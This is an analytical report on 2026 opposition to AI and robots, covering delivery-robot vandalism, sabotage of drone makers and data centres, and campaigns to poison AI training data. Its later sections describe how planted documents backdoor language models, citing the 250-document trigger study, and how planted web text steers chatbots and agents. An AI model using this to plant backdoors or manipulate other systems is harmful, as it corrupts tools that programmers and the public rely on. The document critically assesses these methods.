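Starship began delivering for Uber Eats in Sheffield, in northern England, in March 2026. The service covered around 50,000 households, according to Retail Gazette's *Starship Technologies delivery robots pulled from Sheffield after five-month trial*. Lisa Johnson, who handles public affairs for Starship, says in Sheffield Tribune's *Robot wars are raging in Meersbrook* that the city had about 15 robots, usually with six out at once.

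Within weeks, someone in the suburb of Meersbrook had torn the aerials off two of them, more than an eighth of the local fleet, and sprayed them with slogans including "off our streets". According to the Russian technology site iXBT (2026), people also put traffic cones behind robots at their charging stations to keep them there, and snapped off the flags that make the robots easier to see. If anything, breaking the flags made collisions with pedestrians more likely.

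Nobody appears to have claimed responsibility for the graffiti, although the slogan plainly expresses opposition. Alex Maxwell, a local resident, came across a woman tipping a robot onto its side so that it couldn't make deliveries. The woman called this "non-destructive civil disobedience".

Starship ended its Sheffield delivery service in August, after about five months. Retail Systems' *Starship Technologies 'pulls delivery robots' from Sheffield after 5 months*, which cites the Sheffield Star, links the withdrawal to "a spate of vandalism". Ryan Case, a Starship manager, said vandalism was "not a factor". He described the withdrawal as a commercial decision and the natural end of a pilot, and said the robots might return.

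The timing somewhat supports Starship's account. The painted robots made the news in the spring, and the service ran for months afterwards. The Tribune wrote in April that the local rebellion was already weakening. Business also looked poor. Few takeaways had signed up, Maxwell had never seen a robot complete a trip, and an order to a friend of his took an hour and a half. Starship also decided to leave more than 60 American campuses for what it called strategic reasons, so it does close services that have not faced organised attacks.

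The reports mention no end date announced in advance, which would have been the best evidence that the trial finished on schedule. A "commercial decision" could also reflect hostility, if residents' objections put off customers and takeaways or if repair costs reduced an already small income. Local opposition may have contributed to the withdrawal, but there is no good evidence that vandals forced it.

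### What the published rates measure

The best-known vandalism rate comes from Kiwibot, a start-up that ran small delivery robots in Berkeley, California. Its chief executive, Felipe Chávez, said people had reported vandalism during about 1,600 of 80,000 deliveries, or 2 per cent. The figure, which appears in The Bold Italic's *Why Do I Want to Kick Those Cute Little Food-Delivery Robots?*, covers one company in one university city and dates from around 2019 or 2020.

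Serve reports that its robots complete 99.8 per cent of deliveries. This does not show that attacks have fallen from Kiwibot's 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, because the two companies measure different things. Kiwibot counted deliveries during which somebody reported vandalism, whether or not the food arrived. Serve counts successful deliveries, so the remaining 0.2 per cent covers failures of every kind, including breakdowns. If someone kicks a robot over and a stranger picks it up in time for it to deliver the food, the delivery counts as a success in Serve's figure despite the vandalism. Serve's figure also leaves out anything that happens to a robot between deliveries.

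A closer comparison comes from Kashani, who told Semafor in April 2026 that human mischief causes problems in less than 1 per cent of 100,000 trips. That is fewer than 1,000 incidents, compared with 2,000 at Kiwibot's rate. Serve may suffer less vandalism per trip than Kiwibot did, perhaps because it operates in many cities or because its robots are sturdier. But both companies supplied their own numbers and have reason to reassure customers and investors. The total number of attacks could still be high because the number of trips is growing quickly.

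### Residents' complaints and the companies' answers

The complaint about space is strongest for disabled people. The British walking charity Living Streets points out in *Delivery robots taking over UK pavements* (2026) that the robots are programmed to stay on the pavement, so when one meets a wheelchair user where there is no room to pass and no dropped kerb nearby, neither can get by. The charity adds that a white cane or guide dog may not reliably detect the robots.

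Starship Technologies' *Accessibility and Robot Delivery* (2026) says that one of the first things the company does in a new place is contact disability organisations. But Johnson told the Tribune that it is hard to discuss the robots with residents before a launch, and in Meersbrook the company planned its public sessions only after the robots were on the streets. Coco instead points to the data its robots collect by scanning the pavement, which they share with an app that helps visually impaired people avoid obstacles.

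Some collisions are undisputed. Two robots crashed into a bus shelter in Chicago in March 2026, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026), which notes that clean glass is harder to see than a dirty surface. Injury claims are more contested. In England, a video shows a Starship robot colliding with Emily Green, an 18-year-old wheelchair user. Starship accuses Living Streets of editing the video selectively and says that Green moved into the robot's path. She replies that she was using a dropped kerb, which is there for wheelchairs, according to Warnes's *How Silicon Valley lobbied to put delivery robots on UK pavements* (2026). In Arizona, a 73-year-old parking attendant sued Starship, alleging that a robot turned suddenly, knocked her down and fractured her spine. Mail.ru News, relaying the New York Post, says that police recorded a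 wound about ten centimetres long on her arm, while the claim of a fracture comes from her representatives.

The robots typically carry about a dozen cameras, and residents of Meersbrook disliked having them near their homes and children. Johnson responds that the cameras sit at knee height and mostly see feet, and that Starship uses the footage only to train its robots or after an incident. She accepts that police could ask for the footage. Maxwell thinks the argument about filming in public is lost because so many doorbells and dashboards have cameras.

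Starship Technologies' *Introducing Starship* says that the robots meet new demand, work alongside couriers and create jobs for technicians. That is hard to reconcile with the company's claim, reported by Jalopnik, that its deliveries cost up to $4 less than a human courier's, since much of the saving is presumably the courier's pay. Coco says that every ten robots create one engineering job. At that rate, the whole American fleet of 5,000 would create about 500 jobs, but this estimate leaves out the courier work that the robots take over.

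The environmental case for delivery robots is better. Jacobs cites an estimate from the consultancy Thunder Said Energy that a robot uses about 1 per cent of the energy a motorcycle would use for the same delivery. The saving would be much smaller where couriers already ride bicycles.

### What cities have done

American cities have mostly studied or limited delivery robots. In 2025, Los Angeles passed a motion, sponsored by Hernandez, asking its transport department to study how the robots affect pedestrians and accessibility. The mayor of nearby Glendale has proposed a pause. Chicago allows the robots under a pilot programme until May 2027, but residents of one ward voted overwhelmingly against allowing them on more streets. More than 3,000 people have signed a petition to ban them in Chicago, and t3n's *Attacken und Klagen* (2026) reports that the dispute has gone to court.

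A few cities have restricted or banned delivery robots. In 2017, San Francisco limited each company to three robots and the whole city to nine because of concerns about crowded pavements. Toronto's council barred the robots from pavements in 2021. Both measures passed by ordinary council vote after disability and pedestrian groups had argued for them.

Councils in England have less basis for acting because it is unsettled whether the robots are legal. The Highways Act 1835 bans "carriages" from pavements, and according to Living Streets, when ministers are asked whether a robot is a carriage, they tend to call it a "legal grey area". In September 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, announced powers that would let companies test pavement robots, among other new technologies. Warnes reports that the announcement followed years of lobbying by Starship.

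Sheffield's council opened a planning enforcement investigation into Starship's robot hub, the one thing it found it could investigate. The hub was at a scout hut that doubled as a polling station, and the council's electoral manager had come across it while checking access for voters. Living Streets says nobody had told the transport and planning officers, although Johnson maintains that the council knew about the trial.

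## Break-ins and arson against drone makers and data centres

While tipping over a delivery robot disables one machine, other activists have attacked drone factories and the data centres and power lines that AI depends on. The damage from a single night can exceed a million pounds.

### The raid at Filton

Huda Ammori and others founded Palestine Action in Britain in 2020. They wanted to shut down Elbit Systems, an Israeli arms company, and to end what they saw as British complicity in Israel's treatment of the Palestinians. In the early hours of 6 August 2024, members of the group raided an Elbit research site at Filton, near Bristol.

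*Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Johnson* (Johnson, 2026) describes the raid. Activists in red boiler suits drove an old prison van through two fences and the shutter of a loading bay. They spent more than 20 minutes breaking equipment with sledgehammers and crowbars, and one of them smashed an accessible toilet to try to cause a flood. Insurers paid out £1.175 million.

Two police officers and a security guard were injured, according to JNS's *Four anti-Israel radicals found guilty over $1.2 million rampage*. Police Sergeant Kate Evans was the most seriously injured. Samuel Corner, one of the activists, fractured her spine when he hit her in the back with a sledgehammer while she was on her knees trying to arrest someone else. Almost two years later she had still not returned to full duties. The Bristol Cable's *Palestine Action's 'Filton 6' cleared in 'huge victory for moral courage'*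 (2026) reports that Corner's lawyers said police had sprayed him with an incapacitant and that he was trying to protect a co-defendant whose screams he had heard.

The defendants were open about damaging the drones. Winstanley, in *Victory for Palestine Action as "Filton 6" acquitted*, an account sympathetic to them, quotes Fatema Zainab Rajwani telling the court, "I damaged drones which is what I went in to do." She identified herself in a video as the person taking a quadcopter apart with a crowbar. Elbit Systems UK denies making or supplying weapons for the Israeli military. But at sentencing the prosecution submitted details of the military drones damaged in the raid, according to *Palestine Action Activists Sentenced As Terrorists* (2026), published by the left-wing outlet Novara Media, which supports Rajwani's account of what she broke. Johnson declined to rule on Elbit's conduct because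 the company was not on trial.

AI-assisted targeting was one of the campaign's stated objections, but a minor one. Johnson discusses the defendants' motives at length, including the deaths in Gaza, British arms exports and their disappointment with lawful protest, but does not mention AI. People who opposed arming Israel attacked a drone maker at Filton, and it would be misleading to count the attack as a protest against AI.

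JNS reports that Elbit closed the site in September 2025 "following repeated vandalism", but quotes no explanation from the company. If the vandalism was the reason, the campaign achieved one of its aims there.

### What the juries decided

The first trial, of six people, ended in February 2026 after they had spent about 17 months in custody. The jury acquitted all six of aggravated burglary, which means breaking in with a weapon and carries a maximum sentence of life. It also acquitted three of them of violent disorder. It could not agree on whether any of the six had committed criminal damage, although Winstanley says that five had admitted destroying equipment. This was not an acquittal on that charge, and prosecutors tried the six again, though campaigners had called the result a total victory.

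In May a second jury convicted Corner, Rajwani, Charlotte Head and Leona Kamio of criminal damage and acquitted the other two. It also found Corner guilty of inflicting grievous bodily harm on Evans, but not of doing so with intent. The first jury may have hesitated partly because it heard more about the defendants' motives, which were relevant to the burglary charge that the second jury did not have to consider.

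On 12 June Johnson sentenced Corner to eight years and eight months, Head and Kamio to six years each, and Rajwani to five years and eight months, with 45 days off for everyone but Corner. Each term includes a year on licence, meaning supervised release during which they can be recalled to prison. He also ruled that the criminal damage had a "terrorist connection", which made the sentences longer. The Bristol Cable (2026) describes this as the first known such ruling for criminal damage in the UK.

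The trial of eight more people accused over the raid opened later that month. After deliberating for more than 37 hours, the jury convicted one of criminal damage and reached no verdict on the other seven, who may face a retrial, according to Novara Media's *Jury Refuses to Convict Palestine Action Activists* (2026). Of the 14 Filton defendants tried so far, juries have convicted five of criminal damage, acquitted two and failed to agree on seven.

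Prosecutors did better with a similar raid in Kent, where activists broke into Instro Precision in June 2024. The company is an Elbit subsidiary that makes optical equipment for military surveillance and targeting. The activists overwhelmed one guard with fireworks and smoke bombs and sprayed another with red paint. On 3 December 2026 a jury convicted all eight defendants of criminal damage and burglary, and six of them of violent disorder. The Jerusalem Post's *Palestine Action activists guilty over attack on UK defense company* reports that prosecutors relied partly on footage the group had posted online.

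### The ban on Palestine Action

The British government can ban, or "proscribe", an organisation that it believes is involved in terrorism. It banned Palestine Action in July 2025, a few weeks after activists broke into the Royal Air Force base at Brize Norton and caused £7 million in damage to aircraft. Joining the group or inviting support for it became a crime punishable by up to 14 years in prison.

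Ammori challenged the ban, and in February 2026 the High Court ruled it disproportionate because it interfered too much with free expression and assembly. The ban stayed in force while the government appealed. On 15 June, three days after the Filton sentences, the Court of Appeal reversed the ruling. Sue Carr, the chief justice, called the group "a covert organization which operates with secret cells", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.K.'s ban on Palestine Action under terror legislation was lawful* (2026). The five judges held that the High Court had understated the home secretary's latitude. Carr accepted that the ban could discourage law-abiding people from supporting the Palestinian cause, but the court still found it proportionate.

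The Supreme Court heard Ammori's appeal in November on the single, narrow ground that the Home Office had not followed its own criteria. The Times of Israel's *UK's Supreme Court set to hear appeal against ban on Palestine Action* reports that she plans to go to the European Court of Human Rights if she loses. The court had not ruled by 3 December 2026, and the ban remained in force, according to The Times of Israel's *8 Palestine Action activists convicted over attack on UK defense company* (2026). The United States also designated the group a foreign terrorist organisation in August.

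Most of the people arrested under the ban on Palestine Action have damaged nothing. Arab News' *Palestine Action ban drives surge in UK terror-related arrests* reports 3,867 terrorism-related arrests in the year to June 2026, 3,630 of them for expressing support for the group, often by holding a sign. By the article's own figures, the total is about 3.6 times the 1976 peak of 1,076 during the Troubles, the conflict over Northern Ireland, and not ten times the peak as the article states. The total is roughly 11 times the yearly average for 1974 to 1995.

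### Whether property damage is terrorism

Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 defines terrorism broadly. An action must be of a listed kind, be meant to advance a political or similar cause, and aim to influence a government or intimidate the public or a section of it. The list includes serious violence and endangering life, but also "serious damage to property" and serious disruption of an electronic system. A political hack that disabled a large fleet of robots might therefore count as terrorism even if it caused no physical damage.

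At the Filton sentencing, the defence argued that property damage should count only if it puts people at risk. Johnson (2026) rejected this in his written ruling in *R v Head and others* because the Act separates the kinds of action with the word "or", so property damage is enough by itself. He also said that "serious" sets a very high bar in this context, and that the Filton damage cleared it.

The defence had a better argument about purpose. Its lawyers said that the activists wanted to destroy weapons before Israel could use them, not to influence a government. Johnson accepted this for the Israeli government, but he was sure that the activists also wanted to put pressure on the British government and intimidate people who worked for Elbit and its partners. The group had smashed a toilet and sprayed paint on the walls, which had no effect on any weapon, and had filmed the raid for social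 media.

One argument for treating such damage as terrorism is that it can coerce people much as violence does. An employee who has seen a van come through the shutter may well be too frightened to go back to work, even if nobody meant to hurt her. Such raids also endanger anyone there. Johnson accepted that the Filton activists had not planned to injure anyone, but they knew guards would be on the site, and he found them reckless about who might be behind the shutter.

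Opponents argue that ordinary criminal law is severe enough. Criminal damage already carries up to ten years in prison, and Johnson started at five years, above the normal sentencing range, before considering terrorism. He then raised the sentence to seven years for the terrorist connection and other aggravating factors, such as the forced entry, before reducing it for good character and other mitigation. The terrorism finding also brought the extra year on licence and 15 years of reporting requirements, although prosecutors had never charged the four with a terrorist offence. Jonathan Hall, the government's independent reviewer of terrorism law, has called the property test "clearly very wide", though Johnson replied that narrowing it is Parliament's job.

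Raza Husain, Ammori's barrister, told the Supreme Court that only three of Palestine Action's 385 actions met the legal definition of terrorism. That proportion is a weak argument by itself, since holding 382 marches would not excuse a group for three bombings. His stronger point is that the three actions qualified only because of property damage, and that no other organisation on the list of nearly 100 is there for that alone. The government's barrister, James Eadie, replied that serious property damage can be terrorism without violence against people.

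Both sides have also argued over the suffragettes. Yeni Şafak's *Palestine Action challenges UK terror ban at Supreme Court* reports Husain's claim that they used tactics comparable to or more extreme than Palestine Action's, whereas Carr had said they operated openly. The historical record supports Husain, because suffragettes secretly planted bombs and set fires before the First World War. But Parliament adopted the present definition of terrorism only in 2000, so earlier restraint is weak evidence of what the law now allows.

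The objections are stronger against the ban than against the Filton sentences. Only people who caused the damage can get a longer sentence, and only if a judge is sure of their purpose. Under the ban, a pensioner can commit a crime by holding up a sign that supports the group. The Court of Appeal answered that the group openly promotes unlawful violence amounting to terrorism, so supporting it is not the same as supporting the Palestinian cause. Even if the court is right, it is a separate question whether that justifies thousands of arrests.

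### Attacks on data centres and the power grid

Mauro Lubrano, who studies political violence at the University of Bath, groups a different set of attacks as "anti-technology extremism". By this he means a family of views whose holders see technology as a threat to humanity and ultimately aim to eradicate it. He does not include Palestine Action. The table lists attacks from 2025 and 2026 that he gives as examples in *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026).

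| Date | Target | Claim or reported motive | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Tesla dealerships in several European cities | Anarchist blogs called for attacks on Tesla as a symbol of surveillance and environmental harm | Damage to dealerships |
| 2025, during the Cannes Film Festival | A substation and pylons | An anonymous statement named the festival and nearby technology factories | Disruption to about 160,000 homes |
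| 2025 | Pylons near the Adlershof technology park, Berlin | Lubrano attributes the attack to anarchists | Power cuts lasting days for tens of thousands of households; tens of millions of euros in damage |
| November 2025 | Building site of an AI campus at an Equinix data centre in Meudon, France | An anarchist cell accused Equinix of complicity in surveillance and genocide | Fire at the site |
| January 2026 | Power cables in Berlin | The Vulkangruppe ("volcano group") cited fossil fuels and the power demand of AI data centres | Power cuts for 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses |
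| 6 April 2026 | A city councillor's home in Indianapolis | Reportedly tensions over a planned data centre | Shots fired at the home |
| 7 April 2026 | A research centre under construction in Pisa, and electrical sites near Bourges, France | Anarchist cells objected to links between technology, research and war | A power cut at arms factories near Bourges |
| 10 April 2026 | Sam Altman's home | The suspect reportedly carried a manifesto about the dangers of AI | No injury to Altman |

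Lubrano reports no deaths in these attacks. The power cuts probably did the most harm, and most of it fell on people unconnected to the intended target. A fault in a power line affects everyone who depends on it, as does a fault in the shared servers of a robot fleet. In 2024 the Vulkangruppe also cut the power to Tesla's factory at Grünheide, near Berlin. Production stopped for several days, and Tesla put its losses at several hundred million euros, well over a hundred times the insurance payment for Filton.

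The stated motives may not be reliable, since someone other than the attackers could have posted the anonymous statements online. Even if the statements are all genuine, only four of the eight entries have AI or data centres as a stated or reported reason. The motive for the Meudon fire also overlaps with Palestine Action's cause, because the cell said that Equinix worked with companies whose AI helped the war in Gaza. Lubrano thinks scattered cells and individuals are converging on similar targets, rather than acting as part of a single campaign.

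### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Most of the attacks in the table were on property, but on 10 April 2026 someone firebombed the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Hours later police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, who was allegedly trying to break into the company's headquarters. He has pleaded not guilty, and his defence says he was having a mental-health crisis.

According to Lubrano, Moreno-Gama reportedly carried a manifesto about the danger AI poses to human existence. It allegedly said that if he was going to call on others to kill, he had to set an example. Lubrano quotes this sentence in two slightly different wordings, so the exact text is uncertain. Months earlier, in a podcast interview, Moreno-Gama had reportedly suggested "Luigi'ing" technology executives, a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare.

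A mental-health crisis and a political motive can coexist, and the court will decide how much weight each deserves. If the defence is right, though, the case is weaker evidence of where the wider opposition to AI is heading. Lubrano worries more about imitators. *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) reports online sympathy for the attacker, including a comment that "this should be a nightly occurrence".

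The attack also drew attention to two groups that campaign against advanced AI. Pause AI wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful systems until someone can show they are safe, and it relies on lobbying and lawful protest. Stop AI wants a permanent ban, and its members have blocked the entrances to OpenAI's offices and accepted arrest. Both groups reject violence and distanced themselves from the attack.

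Their critics say that this is not enough, because telling people that AI may kill everyone can lead some of them to violence whatever rules the speaker sets. This is somewhat plausible psychologically, since someone who sincerely expects human extinction within a few years may see a firebombing to prevent it as a small harm compared with extinction. Lubrano also links apocalyptic beliefs to escalation, although he is writing about anti-technology extremists, not these two groups.

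But the belief is not by itself a reason for violence. Killing one executive would leave his company and all its rivals in place, and would probably discredit everyone who shared the attacker's fears. People who aren't activists also give the warning, including Altman, who signed a public statement in 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. If the warning causes violence, the people who build the technology share some of the responsibility. A call to harm named executives is much closer to incitement than a claim about what AI might do, and critics who treat the two as the same make the risk harder to discuss.

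One case is not enough to show whether groups like Pause AI make violence more or less likely. They might draw frightened people towards extreme beliefs, or give people who already hold those beliefs something peaceful to do. Opponents of AI can also interfere without violence, for example through data poisoning.

### What the extremism label covers

Lubrano calls the recent attacks part of an "ongoing escalation", but he says that nobody has a comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks. Without one, it is hard to tell whether violence is rising or just getting more attention. The figures he cites from Europol, the European Union's police agency, do not show a steady increase. Left-wing and anarchist attacks made up 46 per cent of terrorist attacks in Europe in 2023, 26 per cent in 2024 and 36 per cent in 2025. Those percentages cover every left-wing cause, include foiled attempts,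 and depend on how many attacks other groups carried out.

He proposes recoding attacks that researchers have filed under other headings in existing databases. He has some reason to, since many researchers have classed Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", as an environmentalist. Kaczynski killed three people with bombs between 1978 and 1996 in a campaign against industrial technology itself. But recoding could exaggerate the trend if researchers apply the label to anyone who attacks a technological target.

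Some of Lubrano's examples fit his definition poorly. The person who shot at the councillor's home in Indianapolis may have objected only to one local building. Moreno-Gama's alleged manifesto concerned AI, and a person can want to stop AI without wanting to eradicate technology. Lubrano acknowledges that neither case has a clear tie to an ideology or network, but he counts both as anti-technology terrorism. The definition better fits the man police arrested in Rome on 3 April for allegedly preparing attacks, an admirer of Kaczynski who reportedly called for the destruction of modern technological society. The robotaxis burnt in Los Angeles were plainly a technological target, but nobody knows whether opposition to technology was the motive.

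The label matters because police and intelligence agencies act on it. Critics worry that police bulletins about anti-technology extremism include lawful protest, listing a residents' campaign against a data centre beside arson as a sign of the same threat. Lubrano, who shares this worry, says that much of the opposition to data centres has been peaceful and concerns their social and environmental effects. He warns that treating lawful critics as extremists would confirm what violent extremists already say about the state.

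The Tesla attacks show how easily sabotage and public protest can be confused. In spring 2025, anarchists were secretly attacking dealerships while a movement called Tesla Takedown held public protests against Elon Musk's role in the American government. A bulletin that grouped events by target and date would put both in one category. To separate them, police would need to look at what each person did, and most of the protesters did nothing illegal.

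## Poisoned training data and planted instructions

Some opponents of AI try to weaken it by tampering with the text it learns from. Companies train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, largely on text that crawlers copy from the web. Crawlers follow links and save the pages they find, so anyone with a website can plant text for them to collect. Planted text can alter a model only if companies don't remove it when they clean the data before training.

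### Poison Fountain

In January 2026 an anonymous group launched Poison Fountain, which asks website owners to feed faulty computer code to crawlers. The group says it agrees with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens the human species. Its stated aim, as quoted by Futurism, is "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems".

A member told the technology site The Register that people in the project work for major American AI companies. The claim is unverified, and the group had some reason to exaggerate, since a revolt inside the industry makes a better story than a protest from outside. The member also argued that regulation cannot stop a technology that has already spread around the world, and said, "What's left is weapons." The organisers count as activists because they declare a cause, even though they hide their names.

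Websites that take part in Poison Fountain carry links that human visitors don't normally see. When a crawler follows one, the site serves it a page of code from the project's server. According to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*, the code looks normal but contains subtle logic errors that make it give wrong results.

The documentation for *Discourse Poison Fountain*, an unaffiliated add-on for the forum software Discourse, describes a more restrained version. By default, the add-on lists its pages of faulty code in robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which parts of a site to avoid. A crawler that obeys the file never reads those pages, so the add-on can only affect companies that ignore the site owner's wishes. That is a much narrower aim than weakening AI in general. The site owner also takes a risk by passing on material from strangers without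 checking it. The documentation acknowledges this risk, and the add-on serves only plain text by default.

According to a blog post on bubbles.town, the project's Reddit community hopes to serve crawlers a terabyte of faulty material a day by the end of 2026. This target doesn't show how much of the material any company would use.

### Nightshade's narrower purpose

Artists were poisoning training data before Poison Fountain existed. Nightshade, which researchers at the University of Chicago developed in 2023, makes small changes to a picture's pixels that people barely notice. A model that trains on enough of these pictures should learn wrong associations between words and images. Nightshade's makers present it as a defence for artists against companies that take their work without permission, and GZERO Media also describes this kind of poisoning as defensive.

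Nightshade and Poison Fountain differ mostly in their aims. An artist has no reason to use Nightshade against a company that leaves her pictures alone. Poison Fountain's organisers object to the models themselves, so they would presumably continue even if every crawler obeyed robots.txt. The methods differ less, because Nightshade, if it works, also makes the model worse for everyone who uses it, including people who never copied a picture.

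Nightshade may not work very well. *AI poisoning*, a Polish overview (Wilkowski, 2026), cites critics who say that such tools give artists a false sense of security. Automatically resizing a picture can get round the protection. The artist also has to choose one defence before publishing, whereas a copier can try several ways of removing it. This criticism applies most directly to Glaze, a companion tool meant to stop models imitating an artist's style, but Nightshade shares the second problem because an artist can't update pictures that someone has already downloaded.

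### What 250 documents did

Poison Fountain drew on research into how little planted material it takes to alter a model. The main study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), examined whether it takes more planted documents to alter a larger model, which trains on more data. The study was a joint project of the AI company Anthropic, the British government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

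The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns). The training data included 100, 250 or 500 documents that paired a trigger phrase with gibberish. The researchers planted these documents to create a backdoor, so that the model would produce gibberish when the trigger appeared in a prompt and write normally otherwise. They also varied the amount of ordinary data for the two smaller sizes and trained three models for every combination, for a total of 72.

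The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest.

The planted documents made up a tiny share of the data. A token is a word or a piece of one, and the documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contained 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens. The researchers gave each model about 20 training tokens per parameter, which for 13 billion parameters means 260 billion tokens. Dividing 420,000 by 260 billion gives 0.0000016, or 0.00016 per cent, roughly one token in 620,000. The same calculation for all four models gives:

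| Model size (parameters) | Training data (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 planted documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, for example 0.1 per cent. For the largest model in the study, that would have meant 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length. Few outsiders could plant that many unnoticed, but one person with some spare time could plant 250.

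The pattern also held in smaller experiments. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, the researchers planted examples during fine-tuning, a later and shorter round of training, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

The study leaves out several obstacles that an outsider would face. The researchers put the documents into the training data themselves, so nothing had to get past a crawler or a filter. Their largest model was small by the standards of leading companies. They also did not test whether a backdoor survives realistic post-training, in which a company teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor. Souly and colleagues say that they did not demonstrate a successful attack from start to finish.

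### Why a backdoor is easier than a general decline

In *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, Anand (2026) distinguishes targeted poisoning, which makes a model produce an output the attacker chose, from poisoning that lowers its overall performance. The study tested the targeted kind, whereas Poison Fountain is meant to cause a general decline. SC Media conflates the two when it says the research showed that a little malicious data can "significantly impair" a model, because the study's models wrote normally unless given the trigger.

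The difference probably matters a lot. A trigger phrase can be so rare that the planted documents make up nearly all the training data containing it, so 250 consistent documents may be enough to teach the model how to respond to it. Faulty code is mixed with far more working code. If a few hundred pages sort a list wrongly and millions sort it correctly, the model is unlikely to learn the wrong method. Poison Fountain's errors also vary from page to page, so they don't all teach the same mistake.

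A commenter raised much the same objection in *Poison Fountain*, the thread that atomic128 opened on the forum Hacker News when the project launched. The commenter asked how constantly changing material could achieve a specific, measurable result when the published attack relied on a fixed trigger.

Poison Fountain has a better chance of succeeding through volume. At about four characters per token, the terabyte a day that its supporters want to serve would be about 250 billion tokens, nearly as much as the study's largest model was trained on in total. If a large part of that entered the training data of a model this size, it could well do general damage. But that argument doesn't rest on the study, which was striking because it found that an attacker needs so few documents. Volume also makes the campaign easier to detect. A company would probably notice a terabyte a day of similar material,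 even though it might miss 250 documents among billions.

Publicity also makes filtering easier. The project needs volunteers, so it has to say publicly where its code comes from, and AI companies can find the source too. They can block it or train a filter on samples from it. Forum commenters pointed out that another language model generates the pages, so a search for one fixed piece of text would miss most of them. Others thought that standard statistical tests, or a small language model judging each page, would catch the rest, but neither side tested its claim.

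Deduplication, in which a company removes repeated documents before training, would help against copies of the same page on many sites, but less against pages that the generator writes afresh each time. A company can also run poisoned code and easily discard programs that crash or fail a test, though a subtle error will pass if no test covers it. Some commenters also argued that models now gain much of their coding skill after the first round of training, by writing programs and learning from the results. Faulty web pages would have little effect on that stage.

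The strongest counterargument comes from a study in which narrow fine-tuning had unexpectedly broad effects, whose summary Schneier (2026) reproduces in *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*. The researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the robot in *Terminator 2*. When they told it that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the murderous goals of the robot in that film, although nobody had trained it to. They warn that removing suspicious data may not prevent such effects, because the individual examples can look harmless. Training on bad code might therefore change more than the code a model writes. But these researchers controlled the fine-tuning data, which was much smaller and more concentrated than anything a website owner could arrange, and their result falls well short of showing that scraped pages could cause a general decline.

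### The evidence since the launch

Nobody appears to have published a measurement showing that Poison Fountain made any model worse. Outsiders would have difficulty measuring such a decline, because companies rarely disclose what they train on or filter out, and a model can improve for other reasons while poisoned data holds it back slightly. Wilkowski, writing nine months after the launch, treats the rising quality of AI tools as the reason they challenge creative workers. If the campaign has had an effect, it has not been large enough to reverse that improvement.

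IEEE Spectrum reports on older research showing that outsiders could tamper with public data sets made up of web links, since the content behind a link can change after someone compiles the list. The researchers looked for real cases of this and found no evidence of any. Florian Tramèr, one of the team, suggested that there might not yet be enough incentive, though he expected advertisers to find one. After the researchers warned them, the providers of six of the ten data sets added checks that compare each downloaded file with the original. Those checks would catch a picture that someone replaced later, but not a page of code that was faulty from the start.

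The best-known successes of "AI poisoning" mostly do not involve altering training data. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a false web page that ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Leading chatbots were repeating the claim in less than 24 hours. Despite Schneier's title, this is much too fast for retraining to be the likely cause. The chatbots almost certainly found the page through a web search and repeated its claim, without any change to their models. The false answer would disappear once they stopped finding the page.

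Something similar probably happened to the search engine DuckDuckGo. Members of a Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies, and DuckDuckGo's AI summary repeated it as fact. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports that the group has 46,000 followers. Krytyka Polityczna's *To głupsze, niż myślisz. Tak manipuluje się twoim chatbotem* adds that members post a new version of the president's death almost every day, alongside jokes about pop groups. Some members may oppose AI on principle, while others may just enjoy the pranks.

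The same article describes a study by Hal Triedman, Tingwei Zhang and Vitaly Shmatikov of Cornell University. They found that material from user-written sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia appeared in the answers to about half of queries, and that as few as 13 planted words could be enough to make an AI agent consistently pass on manipulated content. This is better evidence of a weakness than anything yet known about Poison Fountain. Marketers can also use the weakness, and the researchers told the news site 404 Media that moderators of these sites are already struggling with marketing posts written for chatbots to find.

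### Who would bear the harm

If a model learned from faulty code and began to repeat its mistakes, the first people harmed would be programmers who trusted its output, followed by the customers who used what they built. An error on a shop's website might put the wrong price on a shirt, but one in software for a hospital or a bank could do far more damage. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of "a huge risk of collateral damage". Large AI companies can pay for testing and go back to an earlier version of a model, but small developers have less money for cleaning data. A successful campaign might therefore strengthen the companies it was meant to weaken.

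Stuff (2026), in an article republished from The Conversation, makes a case for data poisoning as civil disobedience. It cites Rosa Parks, whose refusal to give up her bus seat to a white passenger led to a boycott that ended segregation on Alabama's buses. It also places data poisoning in a tradition of sabotage by workers, including farm workers who broke machinery and hotel staff who put salt in sugar bowls.

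The comparison with Parks is weak. She acted openly, under her own name, and accepted arrest, while Poison Fountain's organisers are anonymous and its method depends on crawlers copying the poisoned data undetected. The hotel workers are a closer match, but their sabotage also affects a third party, the guest who drinks the salty coffee. Guests can taste the salt, whereas someone who uses a program with a subtle error may not discover it until after it has caused harm.

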